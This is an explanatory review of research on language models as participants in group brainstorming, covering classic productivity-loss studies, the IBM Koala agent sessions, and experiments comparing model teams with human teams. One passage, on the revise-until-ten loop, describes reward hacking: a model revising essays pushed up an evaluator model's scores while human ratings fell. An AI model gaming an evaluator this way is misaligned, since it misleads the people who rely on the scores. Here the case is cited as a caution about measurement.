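# Language models as participants in group idea generation: what prompting can and cannot get them to contribute

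## What does it take for a language model to join a group's search for ideas?

In group idea generation, several people propose answers to an open question, such as how to improve a product or what to do with an empty building, before they settle on one. Brainstorming is the best-known form. Researchers have been adding language models to this work since about 2022. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives; ChatGPT is the most familiar product that runs on one. Usually a single person uses the model. Li, Padilla and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies in *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* and found far fewer tools for groups than for individuals.

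A smaller line of work adds the model to the group's conversation as a participant agent, a member that reads what people write and posts its own ideas. Whether a group should include one depends partly on what groups do badly without one, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s.

### Brainstorming and the ideas that groups lose

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, described brainstorming in his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*. He wanted people to finish producing ideas before anyone judged them, and he gave groups four rules: go for quantity, welcome wild ideas, don't criticise, and combine or improve others' suggestions. In a 1957 edition he claimed that with these rules the average person would think up "twice as many ideas" in a group as alone.

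Four people will almost always produce more ideas than one, so a fair test compares a group that talks with a nominal group. In a nominal group, four people work alone for the same length of time, and the researcher then pools their ideas, counting duplicates once. Taylor, Berry and Block ran that comparison in 1958 with 12-minute sessions. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked, roughly the reverse of Osborn's ratio. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, reported 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four ties all came from groups of two. A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found a loss in quality as well as in quantity. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas instead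 of writing them.

Psychologists have proposed three causes. People may work less hard because nobody will know who contributed what, or because their own effort seems dispensable (free riding). They may hold ideas back for fear of judgment (evaluation apprehension). And since only one person can talk at a time, everyone else has to wait (production blocking).

Diehl and Stroebe tested all three. To remove the temptation to free ride, they told some people that the researchers would assess each person individually. In one experiment this raised the output of talking groups from 34.5 ideas to 52.5, but it also raised the output of nominal groups, from 82 to 102, so the gap stayed. Fear of judgment was real too: when individually assessed people expected judges and peers to evaluate their ideas, nominal groups fell from 102 ideas to 66. Talking groups fell as well, from 52.5 to 40, and again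 the gap survived. (Only two groups stand behind each of these averages, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

In the experiment on blocking, four people sat in separate rooms, each with a panel of four lights that showed who was speaking. Some had to keep quiet while anyone else's light was on, and others could ignore the lights and talk whenever they liked. Everyone had 15 minutes to come up with ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

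| Condition | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Ordinary talking group | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, must wait, can hear the others | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, must wait, cannot hear the others | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, free to talk at any time | 102.67 |
| Working alone | 106.00 |

Having to wait to speak cut output by more than half, even for people who could not hear the others. Talk filled only 73% of the ordinary groups' sessions, so a shortage of speaking time was not the problem. Waiting seems to interfere with thinking. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a later survey of this research, describes this blocking as a form of cognitive interference and adds that exchanging ideas can also stimulate new ones once the blocking is gone.

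### Writing instead of talking

If groups lose ideas mainly because members have to wait their turn to speak, people who write at the same time should avoid most of that loss. In brainwriting, group members write down ideas in silence, then read one another's and add to them. In a well-known version from 1968, six people write three ideas each in five minutes, pass the sheet to a neighbour, and repeat until every sheet has gone round, which in theory produces 108 ideas in half an hour. In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting*, Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024) moved the method to an online whiteboard, where students wrote individually on coloured notes before discussing the results. In electronic brainstorming, people also write at the same time, typing on linked computers that show them one another's ideas.

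Both methods help, but how much depends on the comparison. In *Electronic Brainstorming and Group Size*, Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992) had groups of two to twelve students brainstorm both aloud and by computer. The larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas by computer, but the difference was smaller in small groups. The case for electronic brainstorming is weaker when it is compared with nominal groups. In *Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) conceded that the benefit is an illusion for small groups and claimed an advantage only for groups of nine or more. *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, a reply in the same journal, disputed the advantage even for large groups.

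Three or four people in a typed chat avoid most production blocking, but nobody in that dispute would expect them to outperform the same people working separately. So an experiment that compares a group with an agent to the same group without one uses a fairly weak baseline. The benefit that interaction can still offer is stimulation. *Group Creativity*, an encyclopedia entry (Rietzschel and Nijstad, 2020), reports evidence that reading others' ideas leads people to ideas they probably would not have had alone. This is the most likely way for a model's posts to help the people in a group rather than just lengthen the list of ideas.

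### Tool, facilitator or participant

A participant agent is a model that reads the group's shared conversation and contributes content to it. A model can also be present without taking part, as a tool or a facilitator. A tool answers one person's request, and that person decides what to pass on. Meeting assistants that answer questions on request, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Teams, are close to this. *ChatMuse* (2026) contrasts them with facilitator chatbots, which divide up the time, draw in quieter members and organise the group's ideas. A facilitator runs the session but doesn't need to contribute ideas of its own.

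Researchers make these distinctions differently. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) distinguishes between peers, facilitators and experts, who supply specialist information. It treats who starts the interaction as a separate matter, which seems right, because a peer can wait for an invitation and a facilitator can interrupt without one. In the studies it reviews, AI peers were common while groups were generating ideas and absent once groups began sorting and deciding. One system can also fill several roles. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), a person discusses a problem with several AI personas that propose ideas, and can press a button to call in a separate AI facilitator that summarizes the discussion and asks where it should go next.

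Studies sometimes call a language model a team member when the group only used it as a shared tool. Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Enhancing Ideation through Collaborative Group-AI Brainwriting*, describe OpenAI's GPT-3 as "an additional team member", but in their sessions, held in spring 2023, the students typed requests to GPT-3 and copied its answers onto the whiteboard. Because GPT-3 had only what they typed to work from, the results are weak evidence of how a model would do in the conversation itself.

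### One turn of a participant agent

Suppose three colleagues are planning an open day for a town library in a group chat that includes an agent. One of them writes, "Could visitors take home a card from the old card catalogue?" This is roughly what happens next.

1. **A message arrives.** The chat platform notifies a small program that connects the channel to the model. The model itself is not listening in the meantime; it runs only when the program calls it. A silence can also set off a turn. In the system that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, built for casual group chat, ten seconds without a message is enough.
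2. **The program assembles the context**, which is everything the model can read when it writes. It normally begins with the standing instructions, a text written before the session that sets the agent's role, task and manner. The conversation so far comes next, along with any documents that someone has supplied.
3. **Something settles whether to answer.** A reactive agent speaks only when a person addresses it. A proactive agent has some rule for joining in uninvited, often a score that the model gives to its own possible contribution. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that supply information to teams of forecasters.
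4. **The model generates a reply**, a fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities. The same context can therefore produce a different idea on a second run. Some systems swap this step with the previous one: the agent of Liu and colleagues drafts several short "thoughts" first, scores them, and often posts none.
5. **The program posts the reply** in the channel. From then on it is part of the conversation, so the people read it, and so does the model on its next turn.

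Developers have to decide which parts of a group's conversation to give the model. The developer documentation for the chat service Slack, *Developing an agent*, explains that an app can fetch earlier messages in a thread and include all or some of them in the prompt, the text sent to the model. Two agents with the same model and instructions can therefore receive different parts of the same conversation. A long session may also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. The voice agent in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) handles this by keeping a running summary of the main points, though this can lose details.

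Liu and colleagues use a formula to pick which stored items (facts, goals, earlier thoughts) go into the prompt:

$$\text{saliency} = \max(\text{sim}_1, \text{sim}_2) \times w \times 0.95^{k}$$

Here $\text{sim}_1$ is the item's similarity in meaning to the latest message, and $\text{sim}_2$ is its similarity to a one-sentence interpretation of that message, which the model writes first. The weight $w$ reflects how important the item is, and $k$ is the number of steps since the system last used it. When the model writes its next thoughts, the system includes items that score above 0.3. An item with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1 scores well above 0.3 when it has just been used, but after ten steps without use its score falls to 0.299 and the system leaves it out.

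The library's agent lacks information that its human colleagues take for granted, such as the fact that the director refused to give away library property last spring, that only 200 cards are left, or that two of the planners share a desk and have just rolled their eyes at the last suggestion. It also has no record of yesterday's session unless the program saved one. A search tool helps with public facts, and the forecasting agents mentioned above do search the open internet, but the director's refusal isn't online, so somebody has to type it in.

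Researchers can also leave text out of a model's context deliberately. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) includes a nominal condition for teams made up entirely of models, in which no agent's context contains the other agents' ideas. Doing the same with people requires putting them in separate rooms.

### What counts as a better result

The simplest measure is the number of different ideas. To assess a single idea's quality, judges usually rate its novelty (how original it is) and usefulness (whether it would work and solve the problem). Some researchers split these further, as in the framework Shaer and colleagues describe, which has four dimensions: novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. Many studies multiply novelty by usefulness to get one creativity score. On five-point scales, a highly original but useless idea then scores 5 × 1 = 5, while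 an idea rated 3 on both scores 3 × 3 = 9.

Results differ depending on how a study combines the ratings of a session's ideas. Diehl and Stroebe found that nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality of every idea, while studies that used the average found no consistent pattern. This is not surprising, since a total mostly reflects the number of ideas. Others argue that only the best idea matters, because a team will carry out just one or two.

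In blind rating, judges see the ideas in random order and aren't told who or what produced them, which keeps their opinions of AI out of the scores. Shaer and colleagues did this with three experts and six novices, who all used the same written definitions of each point on the scale. But judges in a blind rating may still know nothing about the group's situation, and one unfamiliar with the library might well give the catalogue cards full marks for usefulness.

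Diversity is a property of a pool of ideas, not of any single idea. Researchers measure it by sorting the ideas into kinds and counting the kinds, or by having a computer represent each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are.

Many of the experiments use the alternate uses task, which asks for as many uses as possible for an ordinary object such as a brick. It is quick and easy to score and needs no specialist knowledge. But it doesn't involve a budget, a history or a director, so it can show how inventive a model is but hardly whether its ideas suit a particular group. Here are two made-up pools of uses for a brick, with a judge's creativity score from 1 to 5.

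| Pool A | Score | Pool B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop a door open | 2 | Heat it in the oven to warm a bed | 4 |
| Stand on it to reach a shelf | 2 | Heat it in the oven to help dough rise | 4 |
| Draw on the pavement with it | 3 | Heat it in the oven to press a sandwich | 4 |
| Grind it into red pigment | 4 | Heat it in the oven to keep a takeaway hot | 3 |
| Heat it in the oven to warm a bed | 4 | Grind it into red pigment | 4 |
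| **Average** | **3.0** | **Average** | **3.8** |

Pool B is better on average but much less diverse. Only four of its ten possible pairings combine ideas of different kinds, compared with all ten in pool A. The best score in both pools is 4. If nobody has an oven, pool B loses four ideas and pool A loses one. Still, a narrow pool doesn't always indicate weak thinking. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* reports that people who explore one category of ideas in depth come up with more original ideas.

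The last measure is what the group chooses. In *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, by Muller, Houde and colleagues, groups of three people worked with an agent named Koala and finished by picking three ideas for an imagined client. Choosing is a weak point for groups even without a model. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) found that nominal groups produced more ideas than interacting groups, and more original ones, and asked whether they would also make better choices. Several experiments that Rietzschel and Nijstad summarise give little reason to expect this. The ideas groups selected were no better than the average of their pool, apparently because people prefer ideas that look feasible to original ones.

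The argument that only the best idea matters assumes that the group can identify that idea. A group that can do this gets a 4 from either pool of brick ideas. A group that chooses no better than chance can expect a 3.0 from pool A and a 3.8 from pool B, so its expected score depends on the pool's average.

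## What happens to a model's ideas in a real group chat?

At IBM, Muller and colleagues traced every idea in their Koala sessions from the message that proposed it to the group's final choice. The transcripts show whether anybody took up what the agent posted, which can't be learned from counting a group's ideas or having judges score them. However, the study was small and used a model that is now old, and some of their conclusions go further than their data.

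### Three colleagues and Koala

Eighteen IBM employees took part, in six groups of three who had worked together before. They typed in a Slack channel where Koala appeared as a fourth member, with an "APP" tag so that nobody would mistake it for a person. Koala ran on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and the sessions were held before Llama 3's release in April 2024.

Each group brainstormed three times, first without an agent, then with a reactive Koala, and finally with a proactive one. The proactive Koala drafted replies to people's messages, rated each draft's value to the conversation from 0 to 100, and posted only the drafts that met a fixed threshold. The three topics were how to improve hybrid meetings for remote participants, how to get employees to use a chatbot for HR services, and what to give away at a customer conference. The researchers rotated the topics so that no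 topic was always paired with the same kind of session.

*Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each brainstorm in these same sessions lasted only three minutes. When the group chose its three final ideas, the researchers invited Koala to suggest picks too, but the people made the final decision.

To follow the ideas, three of the researchers coded five kinds of action in the transcripts: proposing an idea, supporting it ("plus"), objecting to it ("minus"), developing it further ("refine") and selecting it as one of the final three ("final"). They also recorded whether a person or the agent had acted. Suppose the agent in the library chat suggests a treasure hunt among the shelves. One planner replies that children would love it, another objects that there aren't enough volunteers, the first suggests a printed map instead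 of guides, and the group picks the idea. The coded sequence would be an idea from the agent, then a plus, a minus, a refine and a final from people. If nobody reacts to the treasure hunt, the sequence contains only the agent's idea.

### Whose ideas the groups chose

The 12 sessions with an agent, Koala, produced 171 ideas, 124 from Koala and 47 from people. In an average session, Koala posted about ten ideas in three minutes, while the three people together posted four. The groups chose 36 ideas, a third of which began with Koala.

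| | Koala | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 124 | 47 |
| Ideas the groups chose | 12 | 24 |
| Share of proposed ideas that the groups chose | 10% | 51% |
| Chosen ideas per member per session | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Muller and colleagues conclude that human ideas had a "two-to-one advantage". The groups did choose 24 human ideas and 12 of Koala's, but this comparison doesn't account for how many ideas each side contributed. Per idea, the groups chose human suggestions about five times as often as Koala's. If they had drawn 36 ideas at random from the pool, about 26 would have been Koala's.

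The rate per idea also has a weakness: it falls whenever an agent posts more. If Koala had added another 60 forgettable suggestions and nothing else had changed, its rate would have dropped from 10% to under 7%, although every group would have ended up with the same three ideas. The human rate is high partly because people suggested so few ideas. A group that wanted two ideas from its own members had only about four to choose from. Counted per member, Koala did better than the average person, since its 12 chosen ideas come to one per session, against two-thirds of one for each person. For a group that has to read everything, the rate per idea probably matters more, because Koala's other 112 suggestions also took some attention.

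It can also be hard to decide whose idea something was. In one session that Muller and colleagues show in detail, the group chose three ideas. One came directly from Koala, and another refined a Koala suggestion. Koala had tried to refine the third, but the group kept the original version, even though one member had raised objections. For roughly the second half of the conversation, only Koala proposed new ideas, while the people reacted.

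Muller and colleagues report that neither people nor the agent, Koala, discussed 84 of Koala's 124 ideas. This conflicts with their report that only 82 of all 171 ideas went without attention. The 82 matches the number of unchosen ideas that drew no comment (135 unchosen ideas, minus 53 that drew one). The 84 makes most sense as the number of Koala's ideas that no person took up, including some that Koala itself later supported. On that reading, people responded to 40 of Koala's ideas and Koala responded to 30 of theirs, which makes 70 ideas with input from both sides. Elsewhere in the paper, this total is 67 or 69, depending on the count used, so this reading is probably close to correct.

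Koala also tended to back ideas that the groups then left out. The researchers counted "runs", in which the same member acts on an idea twice in a row, for example by proposing it and then praising it. Koala had 138 runs, 126 of them on ideas that the group did not choose. People had 33, of which 24 were on ideas that the group did choose. Since one in five ideas was chosen, a member that supported ideas indiscriminately would have about 20% of its runs on winning ideas. Koala had only 9%, close to the 10% success rate of its own suggestions. This is roughly what we would expect if it mainly followed up its own ideas, regardless of which ones the group liked.

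### Does discussion get an idea chosen?

Muller and colleagues wanted to know how an idea becomes final, and their main answer is that shared work on an idea helps. The percentages look impressive:

| What happened to the idea | Chosen ideas (36) | Other ideas (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supported, criticised or refined it | 92% | 39% |
| Someone supported it | 89% | 33% |
| A person and the agent both acted on it | 78% | 29% |
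| At least two people acted on it | 69% | 10% |

Groups chose about 42% of the ideas that had input from both a person and the agent, and 8% of the rest. The paper describes the involvement of both as crucial. (It gives the number of chosen ideas with input from both as 28 in one place and 30 in another; the table uses 28.)

This does not establish that the agent's involvement improved an idea's chances of being selected, because a good idea is likely both to attract comments and to win, even if the comments have no effect. "Joint work" also overstates some of what the codes capture. Proposing an idea seems to count as acting on it, so a Koala suggestion followed by one approving word from a colleague would qualify. Selection is also linked much more strongly to involvement by two people than to involvement by a person and the agent, so if discussion does help, most of the benefit may come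 from discussion between people.

Supportive comments may also fail to explain why a group selected an idea, because people in a chat often choose by expressing support. In 89% of cases a supportive comment came immediately before the selection, and in half of them there were three in a row. In a group of three people and an agent, three supportive comments in a row look a lot like a vote, which would make them part of the decision.

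Researchers could separate these possibilities with an experiment, for instance by having the agent comment on randomly picked ideas and checking whether groups then chose those ideas more often. The Koala study has no such comparison.

Its statistical tests also overstate how certain the results are, because they treat the 171 ideas as independent. The ideas came from just six groups, and each session had exactly three places for ideas, so choosing one left less room for the others. A single unusual group could shift these percentages quite a bit.

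Muller and colleagues' finding that refining an idea was associated with rejection is best ignored, because the figure they give doesn't support it. They report that 69% of the unchosen cases included at least one refinement. This can't mean 69% of the unchosen ideas, because only 39% of those drew any comment. If it means instead that 69% of the refined ideas were not chosen, refinement would be associated with success, since 79% of all ideas were not chosen.

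### Why the groups passed over so much

An obvious explanation is that Koala's ideas were worse. This may well be true of a 2023 model, but no judge rated the ideas to test it, and Houde and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed how many ideas the sessions produced, not how good they were. A group's choices are a poor substitute for a judge's ratings, since groups tend to choose poorly even without AI.

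The groups may not have read everything. Three minutes is little time to write one's own ideas, read those of two colleagues and consider ten from an agent. One participant told Houde and colleagues that Koala "produced so much text so quickly that it was hard to keep up". People can't choose ideas they haven't read. A newer model would write better suggestions, but the group would have no more time to read them.

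A group is probably also more likely to use a model's idea if someone asked for it. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people writing code were far more likely to adopt suggestions they had requested than ones the AI volunteered, which they often ignored. People working alone with the AI adopted 83% of its suggestions, the highest rate in the experiment, while pairs filtered them more carefully and dropped those that didn't fit the reasoning they were developing together. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) gives a plausible reason why requested suggestions do better, which is that they concern whatever the person is working on at that moment. The same pattern seems likely in a fast-moving chat, although brainstorming, unlike writing code or a document, is supposed to welcome unexpected ideas. Muller and colleagues ran both reactive and proactive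 sessions, but their analysis of what happened to the ideas combines the two, so it can't show whether the pattern occurred.

The "APP" tag may also have reduced Koala's support. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human. Readers may care more about who wrote a story than about who suggested a conference giveaway, so the effect on Koala could have been much smaller.

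People may also want the final list to be their own. In a pilot study reported in *Designing Support for Human-AI Idea Selection* (Young-Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 12 people brainstormed with GPT-3.5 Turbo, both individually and in pairs. Participants thought the AI could help early in selection, for example by merging similar ideas, but wanted people to control the final choice. Some doubted its judgment, and others wanted a human to check whatever it picked. One person, however, felt more confident after choosing one of the AI's ideas. When an agent has posted most of a group's suggestions, it may be hard to tell whether people want to make the decision themselves or prefer their own ideas.

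The Koala sessions offer little evidence on whether a model's ideas suit a group's particular situation. Muller and colleagues chose general, familiar topics to give everyone a common starting point, and the client was imaginary, so nobody had a budget to respect or an earlier failure to avoid. Koala's standing instructions covered how to behave in a group and included a sample conversation about an unrelated project, but nothing about these teams or their work. Not knowing about them put the agent at less of a disadvantage than it would in a real project meeting, where the missing facts can rule an idea out. People's own suggestions may have won because they suited IBM better, but the published analysis doesn't sort the ideas in a way that would show this.

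### A newer model, consulted in private

A much larger experiment with a newer model suggests that groups still discard most of what a model offers. In February and March 2026, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Too Late to Prune*) had 148 teams of three students use DeepSeek V3.2 while designing products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Unlike Koala, which took part in the group chat, DeepSeek answered each member privately. It could read the team's recent chat, but teammates saw an answer only if that member passed it on.

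Thirty of the teams had the assistant only for the first 15 minutes, while they collected ideas, and not when they chose among them. The researchers split its replies into separate items and used text similarity to look for each one in the team's chat and final submission. About 28% of the items appeared in the chat, and 15% made it into the submission. That 15% isn't directly comparable to Koala's 10%, because an item in a list is smaller than an idea in a conversation. Both figures are low, though, despite the very large gap in ability between Llama 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

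But the assistant's share of the result was far larger than Koala's. By the end of the first stage, these teams had written down an average of about 20 distinct ideas, and all but one or two came from the assistant. About 65% of the sentences they submitted closely matched something the assistant had written. A team can discard most of a model's output and still submit work that is mostly the model's, because the model produces so much.

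With a private channel, the member who asks the model for suggestions decides which ones the others see. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, nearly three-quarters of the suggestions never reached the rest of the group. Koala posted directly to the shared channel, so all three people had to deal with every suggestion during the only three minutes they had. Private filtering saves the others a lot of reading, but they lose the chance to see value in an idea that the first reader dismissed.

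Huang and colleagues also give a good reason not to treat a high rate of use as success. Another 30 teams got the assistant only in the second stage, when they were supposed to be selecting and developing ideas. They used more of its output than the teams that had it early (24% of the items against 15%), and more of it went into the submission without appearing in the team's chat. About half of the difference in overall use disappears after adjusting for what the teams asked for, since late requests more often concerned text for the submission. Yet experts rated the late teams' products as less creative. An assistant may therefore give a group a better selection of ideas to choose from even if the group rejects most of them.

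### Everyone preferred having the agent

According to Muller and colleagues, all 18 participants preferred brainstorming with Koala to brainstorming without it. Houde and colleagues report that 13 of them liked the reactive version best, far fewer chose the proactive one, and no one chose the sessions without an agent. The participants preferred having Koala even though they had turned down nine out of ten of its ideas.

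Much of what participants praised about Koala had little to do with whether the group chose its ideas. Almost half said the reactive Koala had helped their group get started, and a similar share liked its summaries. Others said it gave the discussion some structure or supplied facts they didn't know. Some found it reassuring when Koala suggested something similar to their own idea, though the transcript analysis would count that as another unchosen suggestion. An idea can also lead to a better one without being chosen itself.

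Koala's help was not always reliable. About a third of the participants noticed mistakes, including summaries with themes that no one had raised. People can also enjoy a session because it is easy. One participant said their group started by asking Koala the question and then mostly narrowed down its answers, which left less room for unusual ideas of their own.

The unanimous preference for Koala is also less solid than it appears. Every group had its session without an agent first, when the format was new, and used Koala only after some practice. The participants were also judging a prototype built by researchers at their own company. They stated their preference at the end of an hour in which the agent was the main novelty, so the survey doesn't show whether they would still want Koala in the channel after a month of ordinary meetings.

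## How good are a language model's ideas when no people are involved?

Nobody rated Koala's ideas, so the groups at IBM may have passed over good suggestions or weak ones. In other studies, models generated ideas without people, and judges compared them with people's ideas. The models' ideas usually score higher. How useful this makes them to a group depends on what the judges knew and on what happens when someone tries to carry out the ideas.

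### Teams of models against teams of people

For *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (May 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues collected 341 ideas from 114 human teams and 4,541 from teams of three or six model agents. Four of the six problems were real: plastic waste, unequal schooling, fragile supply chains and employees who quit. The other two were invented so that a model was unlikely to have seen a solution: a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry", and a discovery that singing in the shower for 20 minutes is good for health.

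The human teams, recruited mainly through universities, talked for up to 12 minutes and submitted one idea per problem. The agents ran on models from 2025: GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3 (which reasons at length before answering), or a mixture of o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 then rewrote every idea in plain language and under 100 words, so that style would not reveal its source. Five trained judges rated the ideas blind. Creativity was the product of the novelty and usefulness ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

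| | Human teams | Model teams | Difference (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.151 | 0.297 | 1.50 |
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 | 1.29 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.08 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves, a *d* of 1.50 means a randomly picked model idea scores higher than a randomly picked human idea about 86% of the time. Nearly all of this advantage comes from novelty. The difference in usefulness is small enough to be due to chance.

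Most of the gap between the agent teams and the human teams was already present when one agent worked alone. Single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, compared with 0.151 for the human teams. The best team arrangement raised GPT-4.1 from 0.253 to 0.298 and o3 at high effort from 0.306 to 0.345. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Hu and colleagues compared the single agent with whichever arrangement had scored best. A group that adds one agent to its chat would therefore get most of the benefit of these agent teams.

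All 60 of the ideas with the highest creativity scores, ten for each problem, came from models. Models also supplied 48 of the 60 most novel ideas and 45 of the 60 most useful. But people did better than their share on these two lists. Human ideas made up only about 7% of the pool, so chance alone would have put about four on each list. People had 12 of the most novel ideas and 15 of the most useful, which is three or four times that number, but they almost never produced an idea that scored high on both novelty and usefulness.

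The human teams were also a fairly weak comparison. They talked instead of writing, which leads groups to produce fewer ideas, and they had to agree on a single answer, which groups tend to do badly. People who worked alone and pooled their ideas might have done better. But these weaknesses can't easily account for the whole gap, since the top 5% of human ideas averaged 0.37, not far above the average model idea.

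### What the instructions changed

The same experiment is also a large test of prompting. When every member of a team is a model, a "discussion structure" is a set of instructions plus a program that enforces the order of events. Hu and colleagues compared five:

- **None:** the agents generate ideas, rate them, and submit the one with the highest rating.
- **Open:** they brainstorm freely, and one of them writes up a final idea.
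- **Instructed:** at each turn, an agent must accept the current idea, substantially revise it or replace it.
- **Progressive:** each agent writes five radically new ideas, putting novelty before usefulness, and the agents then make the most novel ones more useful.
- **Iterative:** an agent proposes an idea meant to be more creative than the existing ones, all the agents rate it against the current and recent ideas, and the winner stays.

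The table gives the averages for teams of three agents with different personas.

| Structure | GPT-4.1 novelty | GPT-4.1 usefulness | GPT-4.1 creativity | o3 (high) novelty | o3 (high) usefulness | o3 (high) creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.313 | 0.674 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.646 | 0.322 |
| Open | 0.342 | 0.658 | 0.224 | 0.465 | 0.711 | 0.329 |
| Instructed | 0.486 | 0.586 | 0.277 | 0.654 | 0.544 | 0.345 |
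| Progressive | 0.483 | 0.620 | 0.296 | 0.673 | 0.491 | 0.324 |
| Iterative | 0.613 | 0.528 | 0.308 | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.343 |

The quality of GPT-4.1's ideas depended heavily on how the discussion was structured. Without discussion, its ideas were about as novel as the human teams' and more useful. Iterative instructions nearly doubled their novelty and raised creativity by 45%. The amount of text the agents generated doesn't explain the differences, and doubling a discussion from 30 turns to 60 had no effect.

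For o3 at high effort, creativity varied by only 0.023 across all five structures. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model already does internally much of what the discussion makes GPT-4.1 do. Instructions still matter for such models, though. Moving from open to progressive discussion raised o3's novelty from 0.465 to 0.673 and lowered its usefulness from 0.711 to 0.491. These changes cancel out when the two scores are multiplied, but the difference would matter to a team that needs a workable idea soon.

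Personas also made ideas less novel and more useful. The researchers gave some GPT-4.1 agents descriptions of real human participants, either the same one for the whole team or a different one for each agent. Different personas lowered novelty from 0.541 to 0.480 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.585, while creativity hardly changed (0.269 without personas, 0.267 with them). Identical personas had much the same effect. The researchers' explanation is that a role ties the agent to realistic, in-character solutions. That is plausible, though a description of an imaginary eccentric might have had the opposite effect.

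Larger teams did no better. GPT-4.1 teams of six scored 0.271 and teams of three 0.280, a difference that could easily be chance, and the human teams showed the same pattern. However, the classic finding that people do better when they work separately did not carry over. Among teams that skipped the discussion, agents that worked separately submitted less creative ideas than agents that could read one another's. This may be because the agents that could read the others' ideas were also told to produce something different, and because agents that write in turn lose nothing by waiting.

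### Revising until the score is ten

In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler arrangement with pairs of an older model, GPT-4. Their human data came from 102 pairs who worked together in an online chatroom in December 2023. The tasks were to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive office parties, and find ways for society to save water. Luning Sun and Xing Xie worked on both this study and the one by Hu and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

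In the main condition, one agent wrote a solution of 50 to 100 words. The other gave it a creativity score from 1 to 10 and explained how to make it more creative. The writer revised and resubmitted the solution until it scored 10, which took just under four exchanges on average. In another condition, both agents wrote and criticised. The comparison was a single agent that answered once.

Three trained people rated the 1,212 final solutions. Both kinds of AI pair scored higher than the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. Both kinds also scored higher than the single agent on novelty in all three tasks and on creativity in two. The single agent scored higher than the human pairs on creativity in the cafeteria and party tasks, but not in the water-saving task.

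The loop favors whatever the scoring agent rates highly. By design, every finished solution has a score of 10, so the score can't be used to tell which ones are good, and human raters did not give them all the same marks. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) shows how this can go wrong. A model revised essays in response to a model's evaluations, and the evaluator's scores rose while human ratings fell.

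That didn't happen to the overall result here, since people preferred the revised ideas. But they rated only the finished versions, so a solution may have been best in the second round and only become stranger by the fourth. The scoring agent asked for creativity, and novelty rose most reliably. The pairs with separate roles beat the single agent on usefulness only in the water task. Luan and colleagues also gave the single agent only one attempt and a different randomness setting. Letting it write four solutions, or revise its own without a partner, would have shown how much the partner contributed.

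### What the judges could not know

In both experiments, the judges read short texts about problems they did not have themselves. One of the highest-rated answers to the "sorry" pandemic in Hu and colleagues' study was a minty edible strip for the roof of the mouth, described as cheap and biodegradable. Its sensors detect the start of the word and close the strip to stop germs escaping. A judge can say whether such a strip would be useful if it worked, but nobody had to build one, and the description includes no evidence that it would work.

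People who might use a product are better judges of the idea. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas from MBA students in a 2021 course with 200 that GPT-4 generated in May 2023. The products were for college students and had to cost no more than $50. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each one. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when the prompt included six successful ideas from earlier courses. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. When GPT-4 reworded the students' ideas in its own style, their ratings barely changed, so better writing didn't explain its advantage.

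Yet people found GPT-4's products slightly *less* novel than the students' (about 36% against 41%), the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The prompts probably account for part of this. Terwiesch and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 for novelty, whereas every problem in the other study called for an idea that was both novel and useful. The opponents differed too, since students collecting ideas individually for a design course are likely to do better than a team with 12 minutes. (The 200 AI ideas also resembled one another more, which is a matter for the next section.)

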